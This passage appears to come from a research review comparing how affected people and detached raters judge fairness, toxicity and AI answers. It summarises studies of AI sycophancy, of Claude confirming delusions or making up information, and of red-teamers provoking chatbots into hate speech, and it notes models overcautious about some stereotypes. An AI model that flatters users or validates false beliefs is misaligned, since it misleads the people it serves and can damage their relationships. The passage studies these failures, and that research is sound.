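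The gap between 66 and 30 percent doesn't show that choosing behind a veil makes people more committed. The 30 percent figure comes from people who knew they had a sparse field when they chose the rule that helped those with sparse fields. Many probably chose it for the bonus, so they had a reason to switch when the bonus favored the other rule. Veiled participants couldn't choose for that reason, so those who picked the same rule probably included more people who believed in it.

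The comparison within the veiled group is more informative, because nobody in it knew their field when they chose. People who had chosen to help the worst-off mostly kept their rule in the new round, while people who had chosen to collect the most trees mostly dropped theirs. Many of the second group may have chosen their rule hoping to get a dense field. But the new round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their rule.

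This result was also less robust than the result for the first choice. The veil made people significantly more likely to keep their rule in studies 1, 2 and 3, but not in studies 4 or 5. In study 3, the researchers had to leave 421 people out of this test because their skill at the game had put them above or below the rank their field should have given them.

### Fairness or caution

Participants who didn't know their own position might choose a rule that helps the worst-off because they think it is fair, or to protect themselves in case they get a sparse field. To separate these motives, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their rule. Two annotators who didn't know which group each participant was in marked every answer that mentioned fairness or equality. Participants also rated their willingness to take risks and their political views.

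In study 1, whether veiled participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 percent of the variation in their choices. Attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and political orientation for 2.5 percent or less. In four of the studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to mention fairness than people who knew their field. One veiled participant wrote that they did not know which field they would get: "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

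This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants explained themselves after choosing, and "it seemed fair" is an obvious way to describe helping the worst-off, whatever the real motive, so the explanation partly repeats the choice. Answers to a general question about risk are much less closely tied to the choice, so they would predict it less well even if caution mattered a great deal.

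Study 4 gives another reason for doubt. Its participants knew that the other three players were bots, so there was nobody to be fair to, but the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off. Caution easily explains this, though habit might too, if people apply ideas of fairness to any group of four without considering who is in it. Participants mentioned fairness less often with bots than with supposed people, which suggests that they paid some attention to the difference.

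The studies leave other questions open. Participants had only two rules to choose from, so nobody could choose a guaranteed minimum and then the largest harvest, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups tended to do. The largest possible harvest bonus was £1.50. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and each decided alone, without having to persuade anyone. Except in study 4, they believed they were sharing the AI with three other people, who were actually bots.

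For the judgment gap, though, the main limitation is the comparison group, whose members knew their field and could profit from the rule they chose. The studies therefore show how people with a stake choose when they don't know which rule would benefit them, but not what a contractor with no field and no bonus would choose for four strangers.

### Veiled stakeholders and detached observers

*Whose Impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2013) did include people with nothing at stake. An earlier working paper with the same title (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 192 students at a German university, in groups of three stakeholders and one outsider.

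An arbitrary procedure gave the three stakeholders a low, a medium and a high starting amount. Everyone in the group then proposed how to divide another 180 units among the three positions, and the computer carried out one of the four proposals at random. Each person made twelve such decisions, with starting amounts that ranged from equal to very unequal. In the most unequal round, the starting amounts were 0, 20 and 100, so adding 100, 80 and 0 would leave each position with 100.

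The stakeholders didn't know which position they held, so they were deciding behind a veil. The outsiders earned 60 units for their decision whatever they proposed. Half of them, the detached observers, also started every round with 40 units. The other half, the involved spectators, received a low, medium or high starting amount in the same way as the stakeholders, and knew which it was. (In sessions that used a slightly different method, some participants decided both as a stakeholder and as an outsider.)

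| Who decided | Could gain from the decision | Knew their own starting amount | Left everyone equal | Average inequality, compared with detached observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detached observers | No | Yes, always 40 | 68% | – |
| Veiled stakeholders | Yes | No | 57% | 45% higher |
| Involved spectators | No | Yes: low, medium or high | 54% | 68% higher |

Detached observers proposed statistically significantly more equal divisions than either of the other groups. Veiled stakeholders proposed less equal divisions partly because some of them gambled. Some gave most of the money to the position that already had the most, presumably hoping it was theirs, and the more willing veiled stakeholders were to take risks, the less equally they divided the money. Attitude to risk didn't significantly predict what either kind of outsider proposed.

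In this experiment, the starting amounts always added up to 120 units and the extra money to 180, so a stakeholder could expect an average of 100 however unequal the division was. In the example with rules M and P, and in the harvesting game, helping the worst-off lowers the total. A cautious person behind the veil has the same reason to equalize in all three cases, but a detached observer who cares about the total has a reason not to equalize only when doing so lowers it. Detached observers might therefore be the less egalitarian group in those two cases.

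Aguiar and colleagues cite two earlier studies that point that way. In a study by Traub and colleagues, people who judged income distributions as umpires were much less averse to inequality than people who imagined receiving one of the incomes. In a study by Amiel and colleagues, participants were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich when they judged from outside than when they imagined bearing the consequences. So detachment doesn't reliably make people more egalitarian, and neither does the veil. In all three studies, though, detached people judged differently from people with a possible stake.

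In the published article, Aguiar and colleagues also describe the detached observers as fairer. This depends on their assumption that an equal outcome was right because luck alone had created the differences. That is reasonable for this game, but it wouldn't settle what is fair when people have earned different amounts or have different needs.

The involved spectators are the most surprising of the three groups because they favored people who shared their arbitrary starting amount, even though they had nothing to gain. When they divided the money unequally, spectators with a low starting amount gave people in the low position about 20 units more than detached observers did. Those with a medium amount gave the medium position 18 more, and those with a high amount gave the high position 7 more, but the evidence was clear only for the low position.

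### Two kinds of impartiality

The judgments of Konow's spectators, who also had no stake, fell between those of the two opposed sides, which makes detachment look like a neutral midpoint. The results from Aguiar and colleagues complicate this, because two groups that couldn't knowingly favor themselves made different choices. People behind a veil don't know which position they will hold, but the outcome will still affect them, so fear and hope influence their choice. Detached spectators won't be affected, so they have no personal reason to worry about ending up in the worst position.

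Choosing a rule in advance and asking an uninvolved contractor can each go wrong in a way that the other avoids. If the two sisters had chosen a rule for assistants a year before their quarrel, one of them might have accepted harsh messages because she thought she was more likely to send them than receive them. A contractor will do neither, so that wouldn't influence their choice. But because the contractor isn't affected, they could approve an answer that both sisters would have ruled out in advance as too dangerous to a relationship they wanted to keep.

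Contractors paid to rate conversations may not be fully detached either. They see the user's side of a conversation and may use assistants themselves, so they have more in common with the user than with the sister, who appears only in the user's account. If a random starting amount can create favoritism, this similarity might too, though these experiments did not involve rating conversations.

When users who know their position choose differently from contractors, the difference doesn't show what those users would have chosen without knowing it. To find out, researchers would need to give the same choice to people who know their position, people who will have one but don't know it yet, and people who will never have one. If the second group chose as the contractors did, that would suggest that the users' self-interest explained the difference. If it chose as the users did, the contractors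 may be overlooking a risk that anyone who had to live with the rule would take seriously.

People can lack experience of the positions they are judging, whether they are behind a veil or detached. In the example with four positions, a table lists the payoffs, so everyone can see that 2 is worse than 6. Outside the laboratory, a veiled stakeholder and a contractor both have to imagine how bad the worst position is. Someone who has never received a message like the one the sister received might value that position at 6, while she would value it at 2.

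## Targeted groups and outsiders rating the same content

To study whether outsiders misjudge how much something hurts, researchers have had people rate content about ethnic, religious and other groups, such as an online post about Muslims or a chatbot's joke about women. They compare the ratings of ingroup raters, who belong to the group the content is about, with those of outgroup raters, who don't.

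These studies use membership in the targeted group as a stand-in for being affected. Membership is easy to record because recruitment sites already ask people about their ethnicity, religion and gender, while the insults a person has faced over a lifetime are hard to measure. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a collection of safety ratings from Google, describes raters' demographics as "proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly".

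But belonging to a targeted group affects the experience a rater brings much more than what they stand to gain or lose. A Muslim rater who reads an insulting post in a paid survey gains or loses very little from how the researchers label it. She might later see similar posts on a site whose filter was trained on the survey, but her few ratings will hardly affect whether she does. Experiences also vary within a group, and some members may never have been insulted for belonging to it.

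### Missed harm and amplified harm

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, compared how members of the targeted groups and outsiders rated posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They took 2,520 short posts that an AI model had written for an earlier data set, half of them previously rated toxic. Another AI model then wrote a hostile and a harmless conversation around each post. Dropping the conversations that seemed unrealistic left 4,302 posts with context, for a total of 6,822 with and without context.

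For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores above 3 counted as toxic. In total, 828 people in the United States gave about 40,000 ratings.

Members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on the toxicity of 27.5 percent of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement missed harm if only group members found the post toxic, and amplified harm if only outsiders did. Amplified harm was more common overall, so outsiders called posts toxic more often than group members did.

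| Group the posts were about | More common disagreement |
|---|---|
| Women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people, Black people | Amplified harm |
| Asian people | Missed harm |
| Latino, Mexican and Muslim people | Neither by much |

The researchers suggest that outsiders overestimate harm to women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people because Americans have become more alert to prejudice against these groups. If so, outsiders may miss insults to Asian people because they have heard less about such insults, but the study didn't test this.

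The two kinds of disagreement can hide each other. If the judgment gap is the share of posts that the ingroup calls toxic minus the share that the outgroup does, then

disagreement = missed harm + amplified harm

judgment gap = missed harm − amplified harm

Suppose 12 percent of posts were cases of missed harm and 15.5 percent of amplified harm (the split is invented). The group and outsiders would disagree on 27.5 percent of posts, but the gap between their averages would be only −3.5 points. A developer who looked only at the averages would think outsiders judged almost exactly as the group did.

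Some of the disagreement must also be chance, since each panel has only three people. If 80 percent of both groups would call a post toxic, and each panel goes by its majority, a panel from one group would still disagree with a panel from the other 19 percent of the time. If the share were 60 percent, they would disagree 46 percent of the time. The 27.5 percent figure therefore probably overstates how much the groups differ. But chance alone would produce as much missed harm as amplified harm, so it doesn't explain why outsiders called more posts toxic, or why posts about Asian people showed the opposite pattern.

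Adding invented conversations as context reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm. If a lack of context had caused most of the disagreement, adding it should have reduced disagreement for every group. However, the invented conversations also gave raters new material to disagree about.

### What training on ingroup ratings changed

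Suvarna and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label posts as harmful or not. They trained separate versions on ratings from different people and tested them on 669 other posts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the ingroup's label.

| Ratings used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
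| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Training on ingroup ratings raised accuracy by 2.9 points more than training on outgroup ratings, a difference of about 19 of the 669 posts. The advantage over mixed ratings was only about two posts, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from training on any human ratings, since even the outgroup's ratings raised accuracy by 8 points.

The test also favors the version trained on ingroup ratings, because it treats the ingroup's labels as correct. It supports the modest conclusion that a model reflects the views of whoever rated its training data. Accuracy scores can't settle whether group members should have the final say.

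Existing moderation tools did worse than the trained models. Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity detector, matched the ingroup on 58.6 percent of posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6 percent. Both tools often failed to flag posts that the ingroup called toxic, while outsiders in this study mostly called too many posts toxic by the ingroup's standard. The tools' errors therefore don't fit well with the researchers' suggested explanation that developers rely too much on outgroup raters.

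### What raters think other people would find harmful

In ModelCitizens, all raters judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Members of that group could rely partly on their own reactions, but outsiders had to predict how the group would react. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), men and women predicted the judgments of both genders and made larger errors about the other gender, especially when women predicted men's judgments. Some amplified harm may therefore come from outsiders who don't find a post toxic themselves but wrongly predict that the group would.

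In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) at Google asked 637 raters from a range of ethnic and age groups to judge AI-generated images. The 1,000 images, each paired with its prompt, came from a project in which people tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures. Each rater saw about 50 of the pairs and answered two questions about each, "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" The researchers scored both answers from 0 to 4 and called them harm-to-self and harm-to-others.

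| Raters | Harm-to-self | Harm-to-others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

(Two of the differences look off by 0.01, presumably because of rounding.)

The first score is a rater's own opinion of a picture, and the second is the rater's guess about other people's opinions. Despite their names, neither score measures a real stake. A man who scores an image 1 for himself and 3 for others isn't weighing his interests against theirs, because the image won't affect him or them.

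Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than its own members did. If "others" meant the rest of the raters, every group overestimated the harm. The average harm-to-self score for all raters must lie between the men's 0.77 and the women's 0.98, but every group's average prediction was above 1. This error is in the same direction as amplified harm, and it suggests that people judging on someone else's behalf may overestimate how easily that person is harmed. But the question didn't define "others". Some raters mentioned people with trauma in their comments, and a higher score for them could be right.

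Women and Black raters gave higher harm-to-self scores, and their two scores were closer together. They might have been reacting to images of people like themselves, since many of the sexual images showed women. To check, Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related images and compared women with men again. In a weighted comparison, the gap between women's two scores was 0.155 points smaller than men's with those images and 0.140 points smaller without them. The researchers did the same for race, removing 200 images related to race or nationality. The gap between White raters' two scores was 0.071 points larger than other raters' before the removal and 0.074 points larger afterward.

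These patterns therefore didn't depend on whether an image showed the rater's own group. Perhaps women's experiences make them more alert to many kinds of harm, including violence against men. That would be a good reason to include women as raters, but it means a woman's higher rating isn't evidence that an image affected her as a woman.

One exception was an image whose prompt involved the n-word. Every Black rater judged the image safe, while every other rater judged it unsafe. About 32 people rated each image, so probably only about six were Black. Still, this looks like amplified harm, and it concerns the group that gave the highest harm-to-self scores on average.

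### Coded insults and blunt complaints

Earlier studies suggest some reasons why outsiders miss harm in one case and exaggerate it in another. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three pools of American raters judged 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ and one was neither. Each comment received ratings from five people in each pool.

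The average differences were small. Outsiders were slightly less likely than the LGBTQ pool to call comments toxic, and didn't differ clearly from the African American pool. They were less likely than either pool to see threats or attacks on someone's identity, but more likely than the African American pool to see insults. However, outsiders judged the most disputed comments more harshly. Where they strongly disagreed with the African American pool, they rated 7.2 percent of comments toxic, while that pool rated 4.5 percent toxic.

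Outsiders and African American raters disagreed in opposite directions on two of the comments. One commenter complained that people can say anything about Mexicans, Hispanics and Black people, but that the Republican Party "draws the line on white women". All five outsiders called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter remarked that a news story had left out, surely by oversight, that a killer was Black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the outsiders did. A rater who goes by tone will disagree with the African American raters about both, because the first comment criticizes racism in blunt language and the second contains a polite insinuation about Black people.

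The DICES collection includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, each rated by 104 people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case from this set, in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent judged the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. The reply contains no offensive word, and its harm depends on what lynching brings to mind. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

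A larger test at Google DeepMind found that outsiders missed harm more than they exaggerated it. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people try to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group rated most of these conversations, and the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders. Members thought the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50 percent of cases, and outsiders in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, which is not a significant difference. Members and outsiders rated partly different conversations, so the comparison is not perfectly matched.

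When explaining their judgments, ingroup raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outgroup raters more often accepted a refusal or disclaimer as a sign that the chatbot had behaved well. But they also objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, even if it hadn't agreed.

Whether outsiders underrate or overrate harm therefore depends on the group and the content. They seem more likely to miss harm when recognizing an insult takes some knowledge of the group's history, and more likely to exaggerate it when harsh words have a harmless purpose. The evidence for this explanation is mostly a handful of examples, but it is clear enough that outsiders err in both directions. A developer therefore couldn't correct the errors by raising all of the outsiders' harm ratings by the same amount, because that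 would reduce the underrating but make the overrating worse.

AI judges, like people, may overreact to well-known prejudices and overlook others. *StereoTales* (2026) compared language models' ratings of stereotypes with those of 247 people in the United Kingdom. The models rated stereotypes about age, income and political views as less harmful than people did, but were overcautious about the characteristics that discrimination rules most often protect. The study didn't separate human raters into members of the stereotyped groups and outsiders, so it doesn't show whether the two judge differently.

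### When members of the group disagree

Replacing outsiders with group members helps less if the members disagree among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted group now use with affection or pride. They asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur against their own group and to say whether they would report each one as hate speech.

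The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the n-word. Many posts gave little sign of who was speaking or why, so the raters had to guess. But when they judged whether to report a post assuming its author belonged to the group, alpha was still only 0.18, compared with 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider. Interviews with seven raters suggested that their personal histories also affected their ratings. All the raters came through professional networks for people in AI, and a more varied sample might have disagreed even more.

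When ingroup raters agree so little, their overall rating of a post can depend on which members a researcher recruits. Agreement was somewhat higher in ModelCitizens, with alphas from 0.30 to 0.47 for its eight groups, but a different set of three ingroup raters could still have labeled many posts differently.

Other recent work also finds that group membership only roughly predicts a person's judgment. In *PluriHarms* (2026), some traits affected ratings of harm only in combination with other traits, and their influence depended on the kind of harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which reanalyzes the DICES ratings, warns against using group findings to infer what any individual values.

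*Who and What?* (2026) looked for characteristics of raters that consistently predicted how toxic they found a post. Only two did so on their own, whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed, and both nearly repeat the question of how toxic it is. Past experience as a target of toxic comments mattered only in combination with how much good the rater thought technology did for society. Having been a target is a more direct measure of being affected than ethnicity or gender, but even people who had been targets didn't all judge alike.

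The same difficulty appears with chatbot answers. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), researchers at Microsoft, worked with disabled people to identify twelve kinds of harm that ordinary safety tests tend to miss. They gave 175 prompts to three language models and collected 525 answers. Some prompts were hostile, and others were everyday requests. One answer about how a blind person can cook an egg included advice to touch the hot pan. In another prompt, someone who felt unsafe leaving home asked for a list of everything that could go wrong. The model gave a thorough list, which an outsider could easily mistake for a helpful answer, though it might make the person's anxiety worse.

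Four raters with personal experience of disability judged the answers, with two raters per answer. The two disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers, or 27.2 percent, almost exactly the rate at which the ingroup and outgroup panels disagreed in ModelCitizens. The tasks were very different, and two individuals will usually disagree more often than two panels, but the comparison shows how much people in the same targeted group can disagree. The raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and barely more than chance about whether an answer treated disabled people with pity.

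The four raters also rated the prompts, and each gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. "Disabled people" may therefore be too broad an ingroup, since a blind rater can be an outsider to a question about agoraphobia. A fifth rater, chosen for expertise in finding AI failures, settled the disputed answers and labeled 57 harmful and 86 safe. Although the study recruited people with relevant experience, this one rater decided the final label on more than a quarter of the answers.

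Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of nondisabled raters, so their results can't show how much harm outsiders would have missed or overstated. The raters also had little personal stake in the answers, because the research team wrote the prompts and none of the raters was waiting for the advice or had to live with the result of following it.

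## Users and outsiders rating the same AI answers

A person who uses an AI for her own task benefits from a good answer, unlike the DisaBench raters, even if only by doing less work. Researchers can test whether this benefit changes people's judgments by having some people use an AI and others read what it wrote.

### Editing a summary and reading one

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of users' and outsiders' ratings, in a project called HALIE. They used four language models, now long out of date, three of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one task, 39 online workers received news articles with AI-written summaries and corrected each summary until it was accurate, relevant and coherent. The workers went through ten articles at a time with the same model, then rated how helpful it had been. Another 18 workers,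 acting as outsiders, rated the original summaries of 100 articles.

| Model | Helpfulness, according to users (out of 5) | Words users changed per summary | Summaries consistent with the article, according to outsiders | Relevance, according to outsiders (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.20 | 12.4 | 65% | 4.07 |
| Davinci | 3.80 | 14.2 | 57% | 3.70 |
| TextBabbage | 3.40 | 16.3 | 89% | 4.15 |
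| Jumbo | 3.30 | 15.1 | 56% | 3.80 |

Users found TextDavinci most helpful and edited its summaries least, while outsiders rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent and relevant. This is probably because TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. Copied sentences are nearly always true to the article, but users still had to rewrite a lot.

Users could also notice whether a model learned from their corrections, which outsiders couldn't see from a single summary. The researchers gave each model the user's earlier corrections as examples of what that user wanted. As a session went on, users had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more.

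This is weaker evidence that users and outsiders judge differently than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. A summary can be accurate and still need rewriting, so a user who calls it unhelpful and an outsider who calls it consistent may not disagree. The users also didn't need the summaries, so their only stake was the effort of fixing them. In another task, writing metaphors, users and outsiders again favored different models, but with 32 users and seven outsiders, none of the differences was statistically significant.

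The newer studies below use far more capable models, but none had both users and outsiders rate the same answers. They show how users judge advice that may be bad for them, and what outsiders miss when they read it.

### Real conversations that users liked

In one of these studies, users and an AI judge assessed the same conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched real conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be "disempowering" users, meaning that it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly looked for conversations that could have this effect.

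A small AI model first removed conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as routine technical help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then used written criteria to rate three kinds of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study and cover about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

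| Risk | Moderate | Severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude validates questionable beliefs or doesn't challenge a misperception | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly has Claude decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
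| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 percent of conversations carried at least a moderate risk. In one frequent pattern, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives, much like answer A in the birthday quarrel.

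Sharma and colleagues applied the same criteria to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

Having a stake in these conversations evidently didn't make users wary of them, but the result doesn't prove that users misjudged them. For two of the three risks, the criteria depend largely on how much the user defers to Claude, rather than on the quality of its advice. A woman who repeatedly asks whether her partner's behavior is abusive, and gets a clear and correct yes, could meet the criteria and still have good reason to click thumbs-up.

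The AI's risk ratings are also imprecise. When the researchers compared them with human labels, over 95 percent were within one level. But a mild conversation that the AI rated as moderate would still count as within one level, and the line between mild and moderate determines which conversations the study flags. Anthropic also notes that people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Such replies were about as common among its choices as among all the answers it chose from. The reward model didn't screen out these replies, but it also didn't show the strong preference for them that users' ratings might suggest.

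### Ratings after users had acted

Some conversations contained evidence that the user had already acted on what Claude wrote. For example, users who had sent a message Claude drafted sometimes came back to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Conversations with such evidence received a much smaller share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

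The study compared different conversations instead of asking the same users twice, so it doesn't establish that people change their minds once they see the consequences. The researchers also often relied on regret to recognize that someone had acted against their own values. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude drafted. Eighty are happy with the result and never mention it again, while 20 regret it and return to complain. A researcher who sees only the transcripts would find 20 people who acted on the advice, all of them unhappy. The error could also go the other way, since someone who loses a friend over a message may never tell Claude about it.

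By contrast, users who had taken on false beliefs gave their conversations a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Some appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Even so, most of the users kept their beliefs.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophantic, or flattering, advice about personal conflicts. The experiments tested how the same users would have rated different advice, which real conversations can't show.

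In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a post on an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged against the author, but the AI model GPT-4o had sided with the author. Participants read either GPT-4o's answer or a version rewritten to agree with the forum.

In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table compares people who got flattering answers with those who got critical ones.

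| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (seven-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (seven-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing, trying to make things better or changing one's own behavior. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more, both to be competent and to be honest.

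Flattery had about half as much effect on people's sense of being right when the conflict was their own, and about a third as much effect on their willingness to make amends. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that people with a stake are harder to sway. People who imagined a conflict read a single answer about a story they had just learned, while people with a real conflict had a conversation about something they had already had time to form an opinion on. The imagined conflicts came from forum posts whose readers thought the author was wrong, but the real ones were fairly minor and deliberately ambiguous. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

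The quality ratings bear more directly on the judgment gap. People preferred the flattering answers by about the same margin whether the conflict was imaginary or their own. Participants in the first experiment, like contractors, had nothing at stake, but the researchers had asked them to put themselves in the author's position. OpenAI's contractors do something similar when they work out what a user wants before rating a reply. If this leads them to prefer agreement as users do, both groups could reward flattery, and a judgment gap of zero would not reveal it.

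A later version in the journal Science, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people. Some were told that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People rated answers higher when told they came from a person, but flattery affected their judgment of the conflict about equally in both cases, so knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of flattery.

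Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral AI for comparison. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism. People may have rated the flattering AI higher partly because the other one condemned them.

### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without taking sides. The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. A control group had no AI, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with one of three AIs, which either flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged their views.

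People with the flattering AI felt more understood after their sessions than people with either of the other AIs, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and were more inclined to follow the advice. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI did (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

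That difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They also found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others. Still, a developer who saw only the session ratings would have thought the flattering AI was better in every way. Users may accurately rate how a conversation felt but leave out a downside that they notice only when they talk to their friends, or that they never connect with the AI.

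In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. So some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. But the two studies measured different things, and people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

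### How much flattery people want

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three AIs, without labels, and choose one to keep talking to. They chose the flattering AI 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

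In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, participants rated a more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. There was also weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest savings or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions they then talked to the ordinary chatbot, and before others to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

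The studies may disagree because they compared different amounts of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already flattering, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored what the participant was inclined to do.

| Study | Flattering AI | Comparison | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approves of the user's actions | Disapproves of them | Flattering AI |
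| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agrees with the user's views | Neutral AI and challenging AI | Flattering AI |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Flatters more than usual | Ordinary chatbot, already flattering | Ordinary chatbot |

All three results make sense if people like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give them and dislike any more than that. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this explanation. In that case, users' ratings would reward some flattery without pushing developers to keep increasing it.

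The difference could also come from what people were deciding. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved real money, and some paid a bonus for the correct answer, so a chatbot that just agreed was of little use. The user in the birthday quarrel gets no bonus for a correct answer and may mainly want to hear that she did nothing wrong. People could want flattery when they hope to be told they were right, but dislike it when they need to make the right decision. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering several levels of flattery for both kinds of question.

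The same experiment shows that a flattering chatbot can still give useful advice. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Extra flattery weakened the shift away from initial leanings. Outsiders, including experts, can misjudge what flattery does to the people who receive it. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

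### What ordinary raters miss

An outsider has no reason to want the user to be in the right, and might therefore notice when an AI agrees with her too readily. Readers of the online forum seem to have done something like this. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts whose authors the top comment had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the author's side in 51 percent of cases. The forum's readers had seen only the author's account, yet they sided with the other person. (The researchers picked the posts for this reason, so they don't show how often outsiders do so in general.)

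Unlike forum readers, who judge what the poster did, contractors judge what an AI said about it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this second task, judging AI replies. They had GPT-5.6 reply to online posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. For each post, it wrote one reply without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist.

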